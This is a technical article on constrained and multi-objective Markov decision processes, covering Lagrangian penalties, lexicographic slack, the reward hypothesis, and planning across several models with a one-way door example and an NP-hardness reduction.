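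The blog post tests both arrangements on a problem with one state and two actions, where the policy must take a costly action at least half the time. In update $k$, the step size is $1/k$ for the slow variable and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the fast one. Only the slow variable converges to its optimal value, so the policy has to be the slow one. The post describes the oscillations and slow convergence as worrying in such a simple problem, and it leaves open a full proof that the method works.

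Another remedy is to remove the tie by subtracting $(x-4)^2$, the squared difference between expected damage and the budget, from the Lagrangian. With a Lagrange multiplier of 4, the objective becomes $76 - (x-4)^2$, which has its only maximum at $x = 4$ and so selects the right policy. But the square of an expected total is not a sum of daily rewards, so the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP and value iteration no longer applies.

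### Penalising whole runs

Jiang and colleagues object that the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that a learned policy respects its constraint. They instead add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalize only runs that exceed the budget. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the run's total cost.

Suppose the robot works for ten days without discounting, and every short delivery causes exactly 1 unit of damage. A plan with $n$ short deliveries has a value of $60 + 4n$, minus a penalty of $\lambda n$ if $n$ is above 4. At any $\lambda$ above 2.4, the best plan makes exactly four short deliveries and has a value of 76. A penalty on each unit of damage could not achieve this, because it would subtract the same amount for the fifth unit as for the first.

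Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected cost of an optimal policy is within the budget once $\lambda$ passes a certain threshold. Their formula can set this threshold much higher than necessary. In the ten-day example it gives no finite threshold, although 2.4 is enough. The policy also may not earn the highest reward that the budget allows. If each short delivery caused 3 units of damage, a large penalty would restrict the robot to one short delivery and a value of 64. A limit of 4 on expected damage would also permit a second short delivery in one third of runs, which would raise the value to about 65.3. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty becomes a limit on every run, so a designer who wants that stricter limit gives up no reward by using a large penalty.

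### Prices as weights

The Lagrangian with one cost is the weighted sum from an MOMDP, with a weight of 1 on reward and $\lambda$ on avoiding damage. A multiplier is therefore a weight that the planner computes from a budget. However, with a solver that returns deterministic policies, sweeping the weight finds only the two ends of the robot's Pareto front, while sweeping the budget from 0 to 10 traces all of it.

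The front also shows when a fixed penalty is enough. Suppose the middle route's reward rises to 9 a day while its damage stays at 0.5 a day. "Always middle" then has the vector (90, 5), which is a corner of the front.

| Damage budget | Best policy | Value | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mixture of long and middle | 72 | 6 |
| 5 | Always middle | 90 | Anything from 2 to 6 |
| 8 | Mixture of middle and short | 96 | 2 |

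With a budget of 5, any penalty strictly between 2 and 6 makes "always middle" the only optimal policy, so the designer does not need to know an exact value. With a budget of 2 or 8, the best policy lies between two corners, and a penalty again leads to a tie. The corners come from a convex coverage set, and the budget determines how to mix them.

The multiplier is the slope of the front, so a designer can use it to judge the budget. At a budget of 2, allowing one more unit of damage would add 6 to the value, and at a budget of 8 it would add only 2. If the owner thinks avoiding a unit of damage is worth about 3 in value, a budget of 2 is too tight and a budget of 8 is too loose.

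### Safety first, with some slack

A *lexicographic* ordering ranks objectives by priority. The planner optimises the first objective and uses the second only to choose among policies that are optimal for the first. Mitten and Sobel studied planning with ordered preferences in the 1970s, and Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought the approach to reinforcement learning in 1998.

Strict priority for safety makes the robot always take the long route, even if a delivery by the short route would cause a billionth of a unit of damage and earn a million. *Slack* relaxes the ordering by allowing a limited loss on the first objective to improve the second.

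With damage first and a slack of 4, the robot may cause up to 4 units of damage, since the minimum is 0. This is the CMDP with a budget of 4, whose best value is 76. With reward first and a slack of 24, the robot must earn at least $100 - 24 = 76$, and the least damage that allows this is again 4. Both orderings select the same mixture, so the slack can matter more than which objective comes first. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) uses "slack" and "budget" as equivalent terms in a framework that covers both CMDPs and priority orderings.

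Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, apply slack to individual actions. For a total slack of $\sigma$, their algorithm first finds the best values for the top objective. In each state, it then removes every action that would lose more than $(1-\gamma)\sigma$ compared with the best one, and optimises the next objective over the remaining actions. If every action loses the maximum, the total loss is

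$$(1-\gamma)\sigma\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \sigma$$

The guarantee holds from every state, whereas a CMDP budget holds only for the starting distribution. But the method can leave most of the slack unused. With a slack of $\sigma = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot may lose 0.4 per action. One short delivery causes 1 unit of damage, so the algorithm removes the short route, and the robot earns 60 instead of 76. Any slack below 10 has the same result, while a slack of 10 permits the short route every day. Wray and colleagues note that one can relax this worst-case bound in practice, and that CMDPs may be the more general representation.

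Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein proposed in 2015 to solve the ordered objectives as a series of CMDPs. The planner optimises the first objective, then optimises the second under the constraint that the first stays at or above its optimum minus the slack, and continues in this way through the remaining objectives. For the robot, this recovers the value of 76. It also brings back randomisation and the dependence on the starting distribution, so the designer must decide whether using all the slack is worth those disadvantages.

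Designers may find it easier to state the slack as a fraction of the best value. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) attributes a rule for this to Wray and colleagues. The rule keeps a fraction $\delta$ of the best value overall by requiring each action to keep a fraction $1-(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, which is 99% when $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both 0.9. The paper warns that the rule may remove actions that some policies within the bound would use.

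The fractional rule can also be too lenient. In a corridor of eleven steps with a reward at the end, the robot can hurry at each step, with a 1% chance of falling and ending the run with nothing. Hurrying once keeps 99% of the best value in that state, so the rule permits it everywhere. Hurrying all the way keeps only $0.99^{11}$, about 89.5%, which is below the 90% that the rule is supposed to guarantee. The best value rises as the robot approaches the reward, so a 1% loss becomes larger in absolute terms. The original rule avoids this because it limits the loss per action to a fixed amount.

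Wray and colleagues also let the order of priority depend on the state. In their example, a car can drive itself on main roads. If the driver is attentive, the planner minimises travel time first, with a slack of 10 seconds. If the driver is tired, it minimises fatigue first. On real road maps of ten cities, the planner sent attentive drivers along more direct routes and tired drivers along longer ones where the car could take over. Planning for New York, with 3,608 states, took about 16,200 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 14,500 for a weighted sum. A graphics processor reduced the time to 526 seconds.

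They prove that sometimes no weights can reproduce such a policy. In their four-state example, the first objective needs a weight of exactly one third for one pair of states and exactly two thirds for the other. The result relies on the priorities changing between states. If the order is the same everywhere and there is no slack, then for any given finite MDP, a large enough weight on the first objective reproduces the ordering. For the robot, any damage penalty above 4 is enough. An ordering avoids the need to choose this weight, which depends on the model.

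Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use priorities and slack to handle side effects that the designer did not foresee. Their agent learns a penalty for these effects from feedback while it works. The method reduced the harm in three test domains. The slack is useful because there is no natural way to weigh a newly learned penalty against the task's reward.

### Can a single reward express a constraint?

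According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. CMDPs look like a counterexample, but people dispute this, partly because they disagree about what "every goal" includes.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, by Szepesvári, uses the tie at the optimal multiplier to argue that no single reward can pick out a policy that has to randomise, if the new problem must have the same states and actions as the old one. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, by Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), similarly shows that stationary reward functions cannot express a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. A primal-dual method is consistent with this because it maximises one reward in each round but changes that reward between rounds.

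*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) asks more generally whether a designer, Alice, can use rewards to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the most recent experience. One way for Alice to define her task is as a set of acceptable policies.

Some tasks cannot be expressed this way. For example, Alice may want a robot to keep left at two crossings or right at both, but never to switch sides. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then left and right are each optimal at each crossing, so switching sides is optimal too. She can avoid this problem by adding the side chosen earlier to the state or, if she needs only one acceptable policy, by rewarding only keeping left.

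Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, look for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary between transitions, can represent the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility:

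- Completeness: the ranking compares any two distributions.
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it remains better when one mixes both with the same third option in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the fifth axiom, which concerns time, putting the same experience before two histories may scale the strength of the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that experience. The rule about crossings breaks this axiom because a later left turn is better after keeping left and worse after keeping right.

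CMDP preferences violate independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with four short histories, and the robot with a budget of 4 gives the same result. "Always long" ranks above "always short" because "always short" exceeds the budget. If each policy is mixed with "always long" at a weight of 0.7 on "always long", the first mixture is still (60, 0), but the second is (72, 3), which is within the budget and earns more. The second mixture therefore ranks above the first, and this reversal violates independence.

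Continuity requires that, when three policies are ranked, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. This fails for the optimal mixture (76, 4), "always long" and "always short", ranked in that order. Adding any chance of "always short" to the optimal mixture exceeds the budget, so the result ranks below "always long", whereas the optimal mixture alone ranks above it.

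A defender of the hypothesis can answer that such preferences are defective, because the acceptability of "always short" should not depend on what would have happened if the lottery had come out differently. The same oddity lets a rare storm use up the budget left over from calm weather. On this view, the constraint is at fault, and a designer who objects to one unit of damage should be able to say how much she objects.

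However, budgets often limit a total for which somebody is responsible. A company with ten robots may have to keep average damage below a limit, so whether it can send one more robot along the short route depends on what the other nine are doing. Independence is a strange requirement for such a company, though it is much more reasonable for a single run that could injure someone.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained goals do not always fit their notion of a goal, and they present their theorem as an account of what the reward hypothesis assumes, not as a refutation of CMDPs. Other kinds of preference violate different axioms. Strict priority orderings violate continuity, which Hausner dropped in 1953 to obtain utilities with several components. In one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an objective that penalises the variance of returns violates the axiom about time, and adding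 information to the state fixes this. A limit on an average conflicts with independence however much the agent remembers.

Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for anyone who starts with constraints on values, but still recommends prioritising research on single-objective problems. An algorithm for a CMDP can rely largely on methods for maximising one reward, provided that another part of the algorithm keeps recomputing the Lagrange multipliers from the budgets.

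## What both frameworks take from having a single model

CMDPs and MOMDPs differ in what they do with several rewards and costs, but both evaluate all of them in the same model. Each quantity $k$ that the planner maximises or limits has the value

$$V_k^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_k(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad s_0 \sim \mu, \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot\,|\,s_t,a_t)$$

Only the reward or cost function $r_k$ has an index. The transition probabilities $P$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the starting distribution $\mu$ are the same for every $k$.

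Planners cannot always rely on having a single model. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes*, note that the numbers in a model usually come from data, published studies or expert opinion, so there may be several plausible models of one task. Hanni and colleagues consider a robot that knows the true model while a person watching it has a different one in mind. In both cases, defining the value of a policy requires a model index $m$ on $P_m$, $\gamma_m$ and $\mu_m$ as well as on the reward.

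Much of the theory of CMDPs and MOMDPs follows from four facts that hold when there is only one model:

1. Each policy has one occupancy measure.
2. All objectives and constraints are linear in that measure.
3. The occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners belong to deterministic stationary policies, so the value vectors also form a polytope.
4. Every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, so stationary policies are enough.

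*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) states that the last fact and the linear program both require the planner to know all parameters exactly and the parameters to stay fixed over time. Learning methods can also depend on a single model. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) studies a method that adjusts the policy directly, without solving a linear program. The problem is not convex in the policy, but the proof that the method improves the policy uses its convexity in the occupancy measure.

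Stationary policies are not always sufficient, even with a single model. According to *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), matching a policy with a stationary one typically requires discounting or a special structure, such as a single target. In that paper's problem, which has two sets of target states, the best policy may have to change its behaviour after reaching one of them. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that stationary policies can also be insufficient in a single discounted model if the constraints apply to parts of the process.

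### A door that opens only one way

A robot stands in front of a closed door, which it can push or pull once a day. Pushing opens the door in model 1, and pulling opens it in model 2. The wrong action changes nothing. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot can see whether the door is open but does not know which model is correct.

Suppose the robot pushes with probability $p$ on every day that the door is closed. In model 1 the door then stays closed with probability $1-p$, and in model 2 with probability $p$. The expected discounted numbers of visits to the closed door are

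$$\frac{1}{1-0.9(1-p)} \quad \text{in model 1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1-0.9p} \quad \text{in model 2}$$

With $p = 0.2$, the discounted time at the closed door is $1/0.28 \approx 3.57$ in model 1 and $1/0.82 \approx 1.22$ in model 2. It is almost three times as long in model 1, under the same policy.

Multiplying each count by the probability of the right action gives the values:

$$V_1(p) = \frac{p}{0.1+0.9p}, \qquad V_2(p) = \frac{1-p}{1-0.9p}$$

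The planner might maximise the worst-case value, which is the lower of the policy's values in the two models. It might instead maximise the value in model 1 while requiring at least 0.9 in model 2. The table gives the best result for each kind of policy.

| Policies allowed | Worst-case value | Value in model 1, with at least 0.9 in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic stationary | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised stationary | 0.909 | 0.917 |
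| Any policy, including those with memory | 0.95 | 1 |

There are only two deterministic stationary policies. "Always push" has a value of 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2, and "always pull" has the reverse, so both have a worst-case value of 0. Only "always pull" meets the requirement in model 2, and it earns nothing in model 1.

For randomised stationary policies, $V_1$ rises with $p$ and $V_2$ falls, so the worst-case value is highest where the two are equal. This happens at $p = 0.5$, where both are $0.5/0.55 \approx 0.909$. The requirement $V_2(p) \ge 0.9$ becomes $1 - p \ge 0.9 - 0.81p$, so $p \le 10/19 \approx 0.526$. At that limit, $V_1$ is $10/10.9 \approx 0.917$.

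With memory, the robot can toss a coin to choose its first action and alternate from then on. In either model, it opens the door on the first day with probability one half and otherwise on the second day, so its value is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$. No policy has a better worst case. Any first action is wrong in one of the models, so the two values sum to at most $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, and the lower one is at most 0.95. For the constrained problem, the robot should push first and then pull. This earns the maximum of 1 in model 1 and exactly 0.9 in model 2.

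These results show that several rules for a single model can fail when there are two. In a single model, tossing a coin every day gives the same expected totals as a single lottery over deterministic stationary policies. In this example, a lottery between "always push" and "always pull" gives values in the two models that sum to 1, so its worst case is at most 0.5. Tossing a fair coin every day gives 0.909 in both models, for a sum of 1.818. No deterministic stationary policy therefore maximizes the sum of the two values, although in a single model every weighted sum is maximized by some deterministic stationary policy.

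With several models, one stationary policy may also be unable to match another policy's occupancy measure in every model. In model 1, the policy that tosses a coin and then alternates has a discounted count of $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$ for pushing and 0.5 for pulling. Dividing these counts by their sum gives a stationary policy that pushes with probability 0.655. The same calculation in model 2 gives one that pushes with probability 0.345. Each stationary policy achieves 0.95 in the model it was calculated from, but 0.84 in the other.

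Letting the copy depend on the day does not solve this. In model 1, the door is still closed on the second day only if the robot pulled first, so the copy must push that day, whereas in model 2 it must pull. The original policy can do both because it remembers its first action, and the failure of that action shows which model is true.

### Does the linear program carry over?

Hanni and colleagues want to maximise the return in a person's model subject to a limit on the return in the robot's model. They argue that the linear program for CMDPs cannot solve this problem. Their argument has the following steps:

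1. The linear program describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which appears in both the objective and the constraint.
2. An occupancy measure depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor.
3. The two models may differ in both.
4. The objective and the constraint therefore need different occupancy measures, although both concern the same policy.
5. Reconciling the two sets of unknowns is not trivial.

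They conclude that existing solution methods for CMDPs do not apply, and add that similar arguments hold for methods other than linear programming.

The first step is correct for the standard program, including the version that *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* develops for countably many states. The next three steps are also sound, as the counts of 3.57 and 1.22 in the door example illustrate. The fifth step does not establish how hard the reconciliation is, so the argument so far shows only that nobody can use the old program unchanged.

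The extension to other methods is correct for the Lagrangian. Fixing the multiplier turns a CMDP with one model into an ordinary MDP, but with two models it leaves a weighted sum of values from different models. For the door with a multiplier of 1, this sum is $V_1 + V_2$ minus a constant. An ordinary MDP whose only states are "closed" and "open" would have an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. Here, deterministic stationary policies reach a sum of 1, while pushing and then pulling reaches 1.9. A primal-dual method can still adjust the multiplier, but it can no longer rely on an MDP solver to find the best policy for each multiplier.

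Methods for MOMDPs also need changes. Hanni and colleagues explain that a method would have to produce a separate vector of expected returns for each model, which makes optimisation much harder than in an ordinary MOMDP. It is still possible if the policy may use memory. Convex hull value iteration can store a pair of values for each way of continuing and update each component with its own model's transition probabilities. For the closed door, the first round gives (1, 0) for pushing and (0, 1) for pulling. The second round also gives (1, 0.9) for pushing and then pulling, and (0.9, 1) for the reverse order. These two pairs dominate the earlier ones, and further rounds add nothing. In larger problems, the list of pairs can become very long.

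Hanni and colleagues consider only deterministic stationary policies, for which this adaptation does not work. Planning under budgets with such policies is NP-hard even in one model, so some of the difficulty they face comes from restricting the policies and would remain if the two models were identical.

### Two occupancy measures for one policy

The obvious fix is to give the linear program two sets of unknowns, $x_1$ for model 1 and $x_2$ for model 2, each satisfying the balance equations of its own model. The objective uses $x_1$ and the constraint uses $x_2$, so the program is still linear.

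The program also needs a condition that forces the two sets to describe the same policy. Without it, the program for the door would return "always push" in model 1 and "always pull" in model 2, giving a value of 1 in both, which no single policy can achieve. The result is still an upper bound, and Ahluwalia and colleagues use bounds of this kind in their search for good policies.

If $\pi(a|s)$ is the shared probability of action $a$ in state $s$, the missing condition is

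$$x_m(s,a) = \pi(a|s) \sum_{a'} x_m(s,a') \qquad \text{for every model } m, \text{ state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Both factors on the right are unknown, so the condition contains a product of unknowns. With one model, the planner can leave this equation out, solve for the counts and divide afterwards to obtain the policy. With two models, the divisions must give the same answer, and this restricts the counts themselves. Eliminating $\pi$ leaves

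$$x_1(s,a) \sum_{a'} x_2(s,a') = x_2(s,a) \sum_{a'} x_1(s,a')$$

which still multiplies unknowns together.

The program is no longer convex. A convex set contains the average of any two of its points. The table gives the counts for the two deterministic policies at the door, and their average.

| | Push, model 1 | Pull, model 1 | Push, model 2 | Pull, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
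| Always pull | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The average satisfies the balance equations of both models, but no single stationary policy produces it. Dividing the push count by the total count gives a push probability of $0.5/5.5 \approx 0.09$ in model 1 and $5/5.5 \approx 0.91$ in model 2, while a single policy must push with the same probability in both.

*On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) analyzes a "blind" controller, which cannot see the state and so must use the same action probabilities everywhere. The same kind of product appears there, and the paper describes the result as a bilinear program. Bilinear programs are NP-hard to solve optimally in general, but some families may have a structure that makes them easier, so the products alone do not show how hard the multi-model problem is. In the door example, a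 planner can try many values of $p$, but with 5,000 states and 10 actions, it would have to search over 45,000 independent probabilities.

For deterministic policies, one can replace the products with yes-or-no unknowns. The mixed integer program in Ahluwalia and colleagues has one such unknown for each state and action, shared by all models, and uses state values instead of counts. If the answer for an action is yes, an inequality limits the state's value in each model to what that action provides. If it is no, a large constant loosens the inequality so that it has no effect. In earlier tests, the program did not scale well to larger problems.

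Even an exact solution of the tied program may earn less than the best policy, because the program considers only stationary policies. In the door example, it would find a value of 0.917, although pushing and then pulling earns 1.

The program is linear again if its unknowns describe whole histories. The probability of a history in model $m$ is the probability of its transitions in that model multiplied by the probability that the policy chooses its actions. The first factor is known and the second is the same in every model, so a program whose unknowns are the second factors is linear for any number of models. Mixing two policies therefore mixes their values in the same proportions in every model. Similarly, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, note that with a finite horizon, choosing a deterministic policy at random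 at the start is equivalent in every model to following one randomised policy with memory.

The set of achievable value vectors is thus still convex when policies may use memory. In the door example, its Pareto front is the line segment from (1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1). But the history program is practical only for very short tasks, because the number of histories grows exponentially with time. Choosing between two actions each day gives over a million possible action sequences after twenty days.

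### Models that differ in only one respect

If the models differ only in their rewards, both frameworks still work. Each model's reward becomes one objective of an ordinary MOMDP, or a cost in a CMDP. Hanni and colleagues note that their problem covers a CMDP with a single constraint in this way. Suppose one engineer estimates that the delivery robot's short route causes 1 unit of damage, another estimates 2, and both want total damage of at most 4. If $x$ is the discounted count of short deliveries, their limits are $x \le 4$ and $2x \le 4$. The robot can satisfy both with $x = 2$, for a value of $60 + 4 \times 2 = 68$.

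Different starting distributions cause more trouble, because the best policy under a constraint depends on where the process starts. In the earlier example with a left and a right state, a policy that meets the budget in one model can exceed it in another that differs only in its starting distribution. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) also uses this example.

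If the robot can observe its first state and remember it, the planner can solve this by using a separate set of counts for each possible first state. These counts do not depend on how likely that first state is, so the planner can use the same counts for every model and weight them by that model's starting probabilities. The program remains linear and becomes at most $|S|$ times as large.

Discount factors can differ for economic reasons. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz mention interest rates, production costs that fall as workers gain experience, and the falling price of computing power. These change at unrelated rates, so a planner that combines them may need several discount factors.

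Suppose the delivery robot's reward still has a discount factor of 0.9, but damage has a discount factor of 0.5. "Always short" then causes 2 units of discounted damage. With a budget of 1, a stationary policy can take the short route with probability at most 0.5, which gives a value of 80. The robot does much better by taking the long route on the first day and the short route on every later day. Its damage is $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$, and its value is $6 + 90 = 96$. Delaying the short route helps because damage is discounted more steeply than reward.

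In *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, Feinberg and Shwartz prove that a feasible problem of this kind has an optimal policy that becomes stationary and deterministic after a certain day, as with a single discount factor. With a budget of 0.75, for example, the robot takes the long route on the first day, tosses a fair coin to choose a route on the second, and takes the short route from the third day on. This policy has a value of 94.2.

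*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that, even without a budget, there may be no stationary policy close to optimal when a planner adds up rewards with different discount factors. In the example, if each unit of damage subtracts 8 from the robot's reward, the best stationary policy is "always short", with a value of $100 - 8 \times 2 = 84$. Taking the long route for two days and the short route from then on gives 88.4.

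Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, gives the standard solution, which is to include the day in the state. The planner discounts everything at the slowest rate, here 0.9, and puts the remaining difference into the rewards. On day $n$, counting the first day as 0, the short route is worth $10 - 8 \times (0.5/0.9)^n$. Its value is 2 on the first day, 5.56 on the second and 7.53 on the third. The long route is worth 6, so the robot should switch to the short route on the third day. Carmon also explains that the optimal policy eventually stops changing in a finite problem because, after some day, the other terms are so small that an optimal policy uses only actions that are best for the slowest-discounted reward.

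Two related results also show that stationary policies are not always enough. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* combines a discounted reward with a long-run average and shows that, as in the door example, randomised stationary policies can outperform deterministic ones, and nonstationary policies can outperform both. Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak (2013), in *Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs*, ask whether a policy can reach a given value on each objective when each has its own discount factor. They show that the policy may need both memory and randomisation, although policies that stop using memory after a certain number of steps are sufficient.

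Recording the day works because the probability of each state and action on a given day does not depend on the discount factor. The planner can use the same daily probabilities for every objective and weight them differently for each. When the models have different transition probabilities, the daily probabilities themselves can differ. If the robot at the door pushes with probability 0.2, the door is still closed on the second day with probability 0.8 in model 1 and 0.2 in model 2.

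### A model label that the robot cannot see

If the robot learns which model is true before it acts, it can use one policy in model 1 and another in model 2. The condition linking the two occupancy measures no longer applies, so the planner can solve each model separately. At the door, the robot pushes in model 1 and pulls in model 2, and earns 1 in both.

This works when the models are competing descriptions of reality, but not when one of them is an onlooker's belief. The kind of robot that Hanni and colleagues study already knows the true model, and the onlooker still judges the same policy by a different one. Memory is also harder to justify here. Suppose model 1 is true and the onlooker believes model 2. Pushing and then pulling has a value of 0.9 in model 2 because of the pull on the second day, but in reality the door opens on the first day, so the onlooker never sees that pull.

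When the models are competing descriptions and the robot does not know which is true, the planner can assign each model a probability and add the true model to the state as a hidden label. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) describes this construction. The robot observes the ordinary state but not the label, which stays fixed during a run. The task is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

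The robot can keep track of what it has learnt through a *belief* $b(m)$, the current probability of model $m$. After it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and observes the next state $s'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(m) = \frac{b(m)\,P_m(s'|s,a)}{\sum_n b(n)\,P_n(s'|s,a)}$$

If both models of the door start with probability 0.5, one failed push reduces the probability of model 1 to 0. If the correct action opened the door only 80% of the time, one failed push would reduce that probability to $0.2/(0.2+1)$, or one sixth, and the robot would still have some reason to push again.

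The observations here carry information about what is hidden, unlike in White and Kim's similar device for unknown weights. Su and Petrik point out that merely being in a certain state can make one model more likely than another. This is another reason the best action may depend on the past even though the current state is fully visible.

The hidden-label problem has more structure than a general POMDP because the only uncertainty is about a label that stays fixed. Suilen (2020), in *Entropy guided decision making in multiple environment Markov decision processes*, notes that the time to update the belief grows linearly with the number of models, whereas in a general POMDP it grows with the square of the number of states. With two models and 5,000 states, the robot updates only two probabilities after each step. Finding the best policy is still much harder than updating the belief, since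 the planner has to account for every belief that might arise.

The construction also needs probabilities for the models. Bovy and colleagues define their worst-case problem without any, and therefore stress that it is not a special kind of POMDP. Choosing probabilities afterwards does not necessarily lead to the best worst-case policy. With a probability of 0.5 for each model of the door, pushing first, pulling first and tossing a coin all have an average value of 0.95, provided the robot switches after a failure. A solver that maximises the average could return any of the three, but only the coin toss guarantees 0.95 in both models, while the other two have a worst case of 0.9. With any other probabilities, the coin toss is not optimal on average, because the robot should first try the action that is more likely to work.

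## Planning for the average over several models

A planner who can give each model a probability may look for the policy with the highest average value. In a weighted *multi-model MDP*, finitely many models share their states and actions, and each model $m$ has a positive weight $\lambda_m$. The weights sum to 1, and the planner maximises

$$W(\pi) = \sum_{m} \lambda_m V_m^\pi$$

where $V_m^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $m$'s own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, introduced this framework with medical decisions in mind. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch developed an infinite-horizon version at about the same time, under the name "concurrent MDPs".

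Most of this research assumes a fixed number of time steps and looks for a Markov policy, which ignores earlier states and actions. An agent following such a policy can act on evidence about the true model only if the current state records it.

### Where the models and weights come from

A case study in Steimle's *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity* (2019) considers how to treat blood pressure and cholesterol in patients with type 2 diabetes. Drugs lower the risk of a heart attack or stroke, but they have side effects and cost money. Two well-established calculators, one from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association and the other from the Framingham Heart Study, give conflicting estimates of that risk. The best treatment depends on which calculator is right, so the case study treats them as rival models and computes one policy for both.

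The weights may express expert judgement, or they may be equal if all the models seem equally credible. The planner may also vary them to see how the policy changes, as Steimle does in the case study.

Models can also come from data. Su and Petrik start with a record of past transitions and a prior distribution over models. They use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior distribution, sample perhaps a hundred models from it, and weight them equally. The policy with the highest average value also has the lowest average *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for the true model. This is because the average value of those best policies is the same whichever policy the planner chooses.

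An average can hide a poor result in an unlikely model. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a policy worth 100 in the first model and nothing in the second has an average value of 90, so it beats a policy worth 80 in both. A planner who finds this unacceptable needs a worst-case objective.

### Why averaging the transition probabilities misleads

Averaging the models and solving the result as an ordinary MDP is exact if the models differ only in their rewards, because each policy then has the same occupancy measure in every model. If the transition probabilities differ, this method can give a badly wrong answer.

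At the door that opens only one way, let each model have a weight of 0.5. Averaging the transition probabilities produces a door that either action opens with probability 0.5, every day. In this averaged model, "always push" has a value of

$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.5}{0.55} \approx 0.909$$

Always pushing is worth 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2, so its true average is only 0.5. In the averaged model, each push is an independent coin toss, so a robot that keeps pushing is sure to get through eventually. In fact, the only uncertainty is which way the door opens, and that stays the same from day to day, so if the first push fails, all later ones will fail too.

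Every other policy also has a value of 0.909 in the averaged model, including pushing on the first day and pulling on the second, whose true average is 0.95. The averaged model therefore overestimates the value of the worst policies, underestimates that of the best ones, and gives the planner no basis for choosing between them.

Steimle borrows two measures from stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with several possible scenarios. The *value of the stochastic solution* is the true average of the best policy minus that of the policy that is optimal for the averaged model. In the door example this is 0.45 if the planner breaks the tie in favour of "always push". The *expected value of perfect information* is the gain from learning the true model before choosing a policy, here $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$. In this example, planning with both models gains much more than finding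 out which is true.

The error is often smaller in practice. In Steimle's experiments on machine maintenance, the averaged model often gave a nearly optimal policy when the models' parameters were close to their mean. Planning with the separate models helped more when the parameters were further apart.

### Why the exact problem is hard

With a fixed last day, some optimal Markov policy is deterministic. If the policy is fixed on every day except one, $W$ is linear in the action probabilities for that day, because no run passes through it twice. In each state, some single action then does at least as well as any mixture, so the planner can remove the randomisation one day at a time without lowering $W$. This argument fails for stationary policies, because the same probabilities apply on many days and multiply together. At the door, for example, a daily coin toss has a higher average than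 either deterministic stationary policy.

Le Tallec first proved that finding the best deterministic Markov policy is NP-hard, even though there are only finitely many such policies. One proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Each clause offers three alternatives, for example "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true".

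Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, turns such a formula into a planning problem with three steps:

1. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, "true" and "false". There is one further state, "done".
2. Each clause becomes six models, one for each order of its three alternatives.
3. In each model, the process starts at the variable in the first alternative. If the action makes that alternative hold, the policy earns 1 and the process moves to "done". Otherwise the process moves to the variable in the next alternative.
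4. All models have equal weights.

The policy observes which variable it has reached but not which clause the model represents, so it must give the same answer for $x_2$ in every clause that contains $x_2$. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the policy that answers according to that assignment earns 1 in every model.

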